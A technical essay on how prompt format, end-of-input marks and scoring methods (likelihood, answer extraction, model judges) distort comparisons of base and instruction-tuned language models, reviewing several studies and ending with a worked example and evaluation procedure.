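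| Prompt | BLEU from English |
|---|---|
| Translate from English to Welsh. / English: [sentence]. / Welsh: | 11.54 |
| Translate to Welsh. / English: [sentence]. / Welsh: | 10.59 |
| Translate from English to Welsh. / [sentence]. / Welsh: | 8.67 |
| Translate to Welsh. / [sentence]. / Welsh: | 6.61 |
| English: [sentence]. / Welsh: | 5.29 |
| [sentence]. / Welsh: | 2.20 |

The fall from 11.54 to 2.20 comes with the last prompt, which lacks the instruction and the label for the source language. It doesn't seem to be a case of BLOOMZ's familiar trouble with continuation, because the prompt still has the full stop after the sentence and the label "Welsh:" at the end. By BigScience's own advice, these should make clear that the input is over.

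The model might instead have translated correctly and then failed to stop, as BLOOM did. Mao and Yu don't print the outputs for these prompts, but another of their scores makes this unlikely as the whole explanation. That score, chrF++, counts matching stretches of characters and words, and it penalizes missing text more than surplus text. If every output contained the usual translation but was $k$ times as long as it should be, a score of $c$ would fall to roughly

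$$\frac{5c}{4+k}$$

The actual fall was from 25.3 to 6.7, which would require outputs about 15 times too long. A few very short sentences might reach that ratio, but it would be odd as an average.

With the shortest prompt, which omits the instruction, the tuned model scored 2.20 from English and 7.15 into English. This is about as well as the original BLOOMZ did before Mao and Yu tuned it for translation, when it scored 3.61 and 6.70. The tuned model may have written in the wrong language or copied the English, and a language identifier like the one Bawden and Yvon used on BLOOM would help to check this.

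Choi also trained with one fixed instruction, but found that small models became less sensitive. The two results may be compatible, because all of Choi's paraphrases state the whole task, while Mao and Yu's shortest prompt gives only a sentence and the name of a language, from which the model must infer the task. Supervised tuning on one prompt may carry over to other complete instructions but fail when most of the instruction is missing.

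### Is preference training the reason?

None of these studies compares a model immediately before and after preference training. The studies by Choi and by Mao and Yu added only supervised tuning, so new preference training can't have caused the changes they found. Their results show that supervised tuning alone can reduce sensitivity, at least in small models and on one task, but not what preference training would add.

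Qin and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity of tuned models to supervised tuning, but their data can't establish this because many of the released models also had preference training. The Mistral pair gives their explanation some support. An earlier version of Mistral-7B-Instruct had only supervised tuning. If the same is true of version 0.3, supervised tuning alone lowered its score by 0.121, more than Meta's full tuning, including RLHF, lowered the score of any Llama-2 model. But the base models differ, and a single pair is weak evidence.

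With fairly little compute, a researcher could test directly whether preference training makes models steadier by running Su and colleagues' 30 separators on the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after preference training, with the same template and scoring. A clearly smaller gap between the best and worst separator afterwards would be the first good evidence that it does. The same test on the models that Lambert and colleagues trained with DPO on labels from five different judges could also show whether the choice of judge matters.

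## What the difference does to prompt-based evaluation

In Choi's product-search test, the effect of tuning depended on whether the model wrote the label itself or software compared the probabilities of the two labels. Every test of a language model involves such a choice, and it matters most when one of the models might continue the prompt rather than answer it, because each scoring method treats a continuation differently.

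### Three ways to read an answer

Likelihood scoring, which Su and colleagues used in their separator test, picks the most probable of the given answers without having the model generate text. In a made-up example, a base model gives "A" a probability of 3% as the next token, "B" 2%, and "C" and "D" 0.5% each, with the other 94% going to text such as a second question. The model would nearly always continue the page if it generated text, but likelihood scoring picks "A" and counts it as correct if "A" is the right answer. In the formula used earlier for BLOOMZ, the method leaves out $P(F)$, the chance that the model treats the input as finished, and measures something close to $P(R\mid F)$.

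Ranking the answer options by probability made sense for early base models such as GPT-3 because, according to *Look at the Text* (2024), they followed instructions too poorly for anyone to interpret what they wrote. For a tuned model, the method can record an answer that the model wouldn't give. A chat model often opens with words like "Sure" or "The answer is", so the probability that its first token is "A" may poorly predict the letter it eventually picks. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresent tuned models' written answers and are more sensitive to the prompt's format than those answers are.

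In extraction, the model writes its response freely, and a program then finds the answer with a fixed rule, such as taking the number in a box. This favours models that use the expected format. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) marked the same answers to MATH-500 with two programs in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* The table shows the tuned model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

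| Model | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Qwen3-14B appears to have lost a lot of mathematical ability in tuning when scored by the first program, but almost none when scored by the second. The researchers checked some cases by hand and found one in which both programs rejected the answer "C" because the reference had the letter in brackets and special formatting.

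The rule for extracting an answer also affects the score when a model answers and then keeps writing. If a base model solves a problem, then invents and solves another, a rule that takes the last number will grade the answer to the invented problem, while one that takes the first may give the model credit for the original.

The third method is a model judge, which reads the reply and usually the correct answer, then decides whether they match. A judge can accept "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital" as the same answer, but it can't find an answer in a reply that doesn't contain one.

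| Method | Effect of a continuation | Models it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | None, because the model doesn't write | Base models that would often fail to answer |
| Extraction | Usually an error, unless the rule finds the right answer in the text | Models tuned to use the expected format |
| Model judge | An error if there is no answer; surplus text after an answer depends on the judge's instructions | Tuned models that answer in their own words |

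### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scoring methods exaggerate prompt sensitivity. The study ran seven tuned models, four open-weight and three proprietary, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates differed in wording, in whether letters or numbers marked the options, and in how they asked for the answer. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the study compared likelihood scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written reply.

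The largest change they describe was for Gemma-2-9B on the ARC-Challenge science questions. With likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper puts the range with the judge at 0.17, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

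The researchers also checked whether different templates put the models in the same order. For $K$ models, the rank correlation between two templates is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{k} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under the two templates. Identical orders give 1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

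| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the second and third columns, since the software couldn't apply likelihood scoring to the proprietary models. The improvement on ARC-Challenge is impressive, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, changing the template still changed the order of the four open models considerably. The last column looks better partly because it includes proprietary models that are well ahead of the open ones, at least on ARC-Challenge, and changing the template rarely closes a wide gap.

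Moving from likelihood scoring to a judge makes two changes at once, since the model writes its own answer and another model marks it. Results on MATH suggest that the second change isn't always necessary, and that a careful rule can work as well as a judge, at least where answers have a definite form. Hua and colleagues compared the judge with a program that simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal, and both gave a rank correlation of 0.96.

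People then marked a sample of answers, covering 50 questions per benchmark with all 12 templates. The replies were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions overall, and on 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. This supports the claim that average scores are steadier than they seemed, but the wording still changed whether the model answered correctly on more than a quarter of the questions. These changes must largely cancel out in the averages.

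Hua and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their result doesn't cover continuation. If a model translated "Je t'aime" under one template and continued it with "beaucoup" under another, an accurate judge would report a real difference. Hua and colleagues show that likelihood scoring greatly exaggerates the sensitivity of some tuned models that can answer. This exaggeration may also account for part of the separator effects that Su and colleagues found in open-weight models, though nobody has rerun that test with written answers.

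### Judges are sensitive to prompts too

A judge is also a language model with a prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording that prompt changes the verdict. Each of 25 judges assessed each of 880 human-labeled items four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

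The repeats are needed because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt is identical. The researchers therefore calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}}$$

where $A_{\text{reworded}}$ is the share of items on which the judge agreed with itself across the two wordings, and $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is the share on which it agreed with itself when it saw the same prompt again. Claude Haiku, for example, repeated all its verdicts on factual statements when the wording stayed the same but only 95.6% of them when it changed, so $\Delta$ is −4.4 percentage points. These are the averages over the judges that were consistent enough on repeats to be informative:

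| Task | Verdict | $\Delta$ in points |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Preferred reply | One of two | −4.5 |
| Relevance of a passage | One of two | −3.4 |

Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the rating scale. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) shrank the effect to −7.4 points. A tester who needs to know whether a model answered should therefore ask the judge for a yes or no instead of a rating.

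A $\Delta$ near zero can be misleading if the model already rates identical prompts inconsistently. DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points on coherence when the wording changed, but it gave the same rating to an identical prompt just 67% of the time, even at a temperature of zero.

Bellibatlu and colleagues are cautious about their results. Models from the same company tend to share habits, and after allowing for this, the researchers could show an effect larger than 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy. They had no judges from OpenAI, and no independent reviewer checked that the paired wordings mean the same thing. They also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark because it always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect score.

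The two studies are compatible. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer. Matching a reply to a known answer is probably easier than checking a fact from memory, so 5.7 points may be too high an estimate for their setup. Average scores barely changed when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but they didn't test rewording the judge's instructions.

Random changes in a judge's verdicts should roughly cancel out over a large test, but systematic ones won't. Suppose a model writes "I love you" and then adds Spanish and German versions, as BLOOM did with other sentences. The judge might accept this reply under one prompt and reject it under another. Changing the prompt would then shift the scores of base models much more than those of tuned models, which usually stop after the answer.

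### One prompt for every model, or each model's own format

A tester comparing base and tuned models can send them all the same text or give each model the format it was built for. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They were extending a 2023 study that had used only text-davinci-002. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, so they chose 41 open-weight models.

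The task tests whether a model keeps track of what a character knows. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to "garage" and "fridge". In other versions, David sees the move, so the right answer changes from "garage" to "fridge".

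By design, every model received the same unfinished passage. The models averaged 56.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best model reached 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%. Larger models did better, but tuning made no significant difference.

The test behind that last result could be unfair to tuned models, because their developers trained them on chat templates. Trott and colleagues therefore retested the 21 tuned models, using each model's own template and adding a question after the passage. The average score rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain. The best models didn't improve, and the highest score still came from the plain passage.

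So the shared prompt lowered tuned models' scores by about 2.6 points on this task. The drop could be much larger on other tasks, because this one suits a shared prompt unusually well. The passage calls for a single missing word, and likelihood scoring means that no model can ramble or refuse. Even in the question version, the template's assistant turn began with "David thinks the wine is in the", so the model still only had to finish a sentence. By contrast, an unsuitable template cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 69% to zero.

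Researchers studying the effect of training need a shared prompt, because it shows what different parameters do with identical text. Native formats show how well each model works when used as intended, which matters more to a person choosing a model. A shared prompt isn't automatically neutral, since plain text resembles a base model's training data more than a chat model's.

A tester can run both designs on open-weight models and see whether the models' ranking changes, but a proprietary chat service offers only the native format.

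### When base models seem to beat tuned ones

In January 2026, Munjal and colleagues reported testing eight pairs of base and tuned models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The base models did much better than the tuned ones when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
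| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the base version of Llama-3-70B scores almost 33 points higher than the instruction-tuned version. The two kinds of model were tested under different conditions, so the gap alone doesn't show that instruction tuning seriously damages ability.

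A problem counts as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. For base models, the software started one attempt from each of the 20 most probable first tokens, then always chose the most probable next token. This produces varied attempts and also gets around the models' tendency to continue a prompt instead of answering it. The French prompt would yield an attempt starting with "I" if "I" was among the 20 most probable first tokens, even if "beaucoup" was far more probable.

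The tuned models generated 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. A temperature $T$ replaces each token's probability $p$ with one proportional to $p^{1/T}$. At 0.05 the exponent is 20, so if two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first is picked about $1.5^{20}\approx 3{,}300$ times as often. The 20 samples will often be nearly identical, so they are worth little more than one attempt.

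Varied attempts can make an enormous difference. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 20 is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

With $p=0.15$, that is 96%. Repeated attempts also helped OLMo 3's base model a great deal on GSM8K.

The researchers also collected answers differently from base and tuned models. For base models, a small helper model extracted the first final answer from each output and ignored everything after it, including any further questions the base model had generated. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and software repaired any malformed JSON.

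Different decoding probably explains part of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it. With eight examples in the prompt, the larger tuned models scored between 91% and 97%. The paper describes no change in their decoding, so nearly identical samples were evidently enough to solve most of the problems.

The tuned models' scores without examples are odd in themselves. Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, scored 67.6%. The five largest tuned models all scored between 58% and 70%, though they vary widely in size. It is hard to believe that Kimi K2 is worse at school mathematics than a model with less than a thousandth of its parameters. A fault in the prompt, the JSON format or the marking seems more likely, and the worked examples may have helped by showing the models what to write. Reading a few dozen of Kimi K2's failures would probably settle this.

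On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the base models also led in most comparisons without examples in the prompt. Here too, 20 varied attempts may have helped them, because many clinical risk scores are small whole numbers. If the answer is one of ten equally likely values, 20 random guesses will include it 88% of the time. The results also need checking because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

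Munjal and colleagues tested whether tuned models always outperform base models that use stronger sampling, and found that they don't. They acknowledge that they didn't give the tuned models the same sampling method, and they leave that test to later work. Their results don't show that tuning makes a model worse at mathematics.

### Tests of opinions, values and personality

Failing to answer a mathematics problem usually lowers the score because the problem has a correct answer, but in a test of opinions, a failure to answer can be mistaken for an opinion.

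*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) laid much of the groundwork for this research. It introduced OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, along with the answers that different groups of Americans gave. A tester can use it to see which group's answers are most like a model's.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used these questions to study three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, with likelihood scoring on the option numbers. Before any tuning, all three models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't learned to answer in this format and that these outputs therefore weren't opinions, so they left the outputs out of the analysis.

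A less careful tester could have published answers that came from the order of the options. If the first option was "very harmful" for one technology and "strongly support" for one policy, the model would seem to have firm views on both. On a personality questionnaire that always begins with "strongly agree", it would seem extremely sociable on one item and extremely shy on the next. Reversing the order of the options exposes the problem, because a model with a real leaning should choose the same answer in either order.

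Base models can still have political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in training documents with those that models expressed on eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88. Most of the base models already showed the political skew of the data. A forced choice between numbers can therefore hide a model's leaning as well as create the appearance of one.

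Refusals create a different problem. When a tuned model can write freely, it might refuse to answer a question about how it would vote. Likelihood scoring ignores the refusal and records the most probable answer option, even if all the options together have little probability. *My Answer is C* warns against the method especially for sensitive questions, where refusals are common.

Refusals are visible when the model writes its own answer, but they still have to be classified. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, collected five replies to each, and had GPT-4o label every reply as support, neutral or oppose. They tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families before tuning, after training on demonstrations, and after preference training. For the base models, they added "Response:" after each question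 to mark the end of the input.

Training on demonstrations had a large effect that depended on the data. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models, raised the share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca's data raised the share of supportive responses by 15 points and hardly changed the neutral share. The researchers suggest that WildChat made the model more neutral because GPT-3.5 often gave neutral, refusal-style replies.

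The neutral label can therefore cover a balanced discussion, a refusal, or a continuation that never answers the question. If a base model responds to "Should we stop immigration?" with four more survey questions, GPT-4o would probably label that neutral. If tuning then makes the model answer in favor, its measured opinion moves from neutral to supportive, although its leaning may not have changed. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 92% of them, but that confirms only that the labels fit the replies. They don't report how often the base models failed to answer.

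Preference training changed the stances less, according to Bhatia and colleagues, who tried three methods on two standard datasets, one of which, HH-RLHF, consists of human comparisons. They call the changes minimal, which fits their PPO results on abortion, where no category moved by more than 5 points. It fits less well on immigration, where SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised support by 18 points, slightly more than the Alpaca demonstrations had.

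The researchers suggest that standard preference data has little effect on a model's opinions because the preferred and rejected replies usually express similar views. To test this, they made pairs of replies that took opposite sides. When the preferred replies supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points. Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions a great deal, depending on how the paired replies differ.

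Newer experiments by Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They first used demonstrations to give models a strong political leaning, then trained them further on a balanced mix of opinions. Further training on demonstrations brought the models back to roughly equal agreement with both parties, while DPO changed their leaning little. The researchers built the training data from survey answers and collected no new human judgements.

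They also handled unusable answers well. Their main score is

$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers that match the majority view of each group. It drops answers that match neither, which averaged between 7.7% and 18.9% on questions that the training hadn't covered. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores with every question in the denominator and found that their conclusions held. Without that second calculation, readers couldn't have known whether the dropped answers mattered.

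### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester wants to know whether model A or model B is better at translating French. The test has 200 prompts of the form "Translate to English:", each followed by a French sentence with no full stop. The tester reads every output and gets these counts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Continued the French | 60 | 2 |
| Translated correctly | 120 | 168 |
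| Translated wrongly | 20 | 30 |
| Correct, out of all 200 | 60% | 84% |
| Correct, out of those attempted | 86% | 85% |

Nearly all of B's large lead in the raw translation scores comes from A's failure to recognize the end of the request. Among the sentences each model attempted, A got 120 of 140 right and B got 168 of 198, a difference of less than one percentage point. The margin of error on that difference is nearly 8 points, so the test gives no reason to prefer either model as a translator.

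The 24-point gap still affects anyone who types requests without full stops. It is misleading only when the tester presents it as a measure of how well the models know French.

Dropping the continuations means comparing the models on different sentences. A's 60 continuations may not be a random sample. If they were mostly long or unusual sentences, which are also harder to translate, 86% would overstate A's accuracy. If marking the end of the input left A's other 140 results unchanged, its score on all 200 sentences could be anywhere from 60%, if it mistranslated all 60, to 90%, if it got all of them right. For B, the same range is only 84% to 85%. Dropping items hides this uncertainty and raises the score of a model that fails to answer the hard ones.

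The tester could instead compare the models only on the sentences that both attempted. That is fair for those sentences, but it leaves out about a third of the test and doesn't show how A would translate the rest.

The tester can get the missing information by rerunning both models with the end of the input clearly marked, either by adding a full stop and the label "Translation:" to all 200 prompts or by using each model's chat template. Suppose A now continues only one sentence and translates 150 correctly, while B continues none and translates 170 correctly. The scores are 75% and 85%, so B is the better translator, though by much less than the first test suggested. If A had translated 174 correctly, its score of 87% would have been level with B's or slightly ahead. The counts from the first test are compatible with either result.

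The rerun should include all the prompts, not just the 60 that A continued. Otherwise A gets a second attempt at its failures and B gets almost none. The marks might also change some of the other answers, for better or worse.

If a model judge marks the answers, its prompt also affects how small a difference the test can detect. A 5.7-point loss in agreement, the JudgeSense average for factual statements, would change about 11 more verdicts in 200, while a one-point difference between the models is only two answers.

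### A procedure for comparing models

1. **Record** the exact model and its training stage, the complete text it received, including the template and any system prompt, and the decoding settings. For a proprietary service, note the date and which parts of the input were out of your control. Save every output along with the scoring rule or the judge's prompt.
2. **Vary** the end of the input first, with no mark, a full stop and a label. Then try plain text against the model's own template, and several wordings of the instruction. Use the same number of attempts and the same sampling method for every model. In multiple-choice tests, change the order of the options. If there is a judge, run it twice with the same prompt and once with a reworded one.
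3. **Count separately** the replies that are correct, wrong, refusals, continuations without an answer, continuations followed by an answer, answers followed by surplus text, and answers that the scoring rule couldn't read. Check a sample of each by hand, especially when a strong model scores unexpectedly badly.
4. **Report** the score over all items, both with the original prompts and with clear end-of-input marks, and give the counts next to it. Show the range across wordings as well as the average. If you also give a score for attempted items only, state how many items each model attempted.
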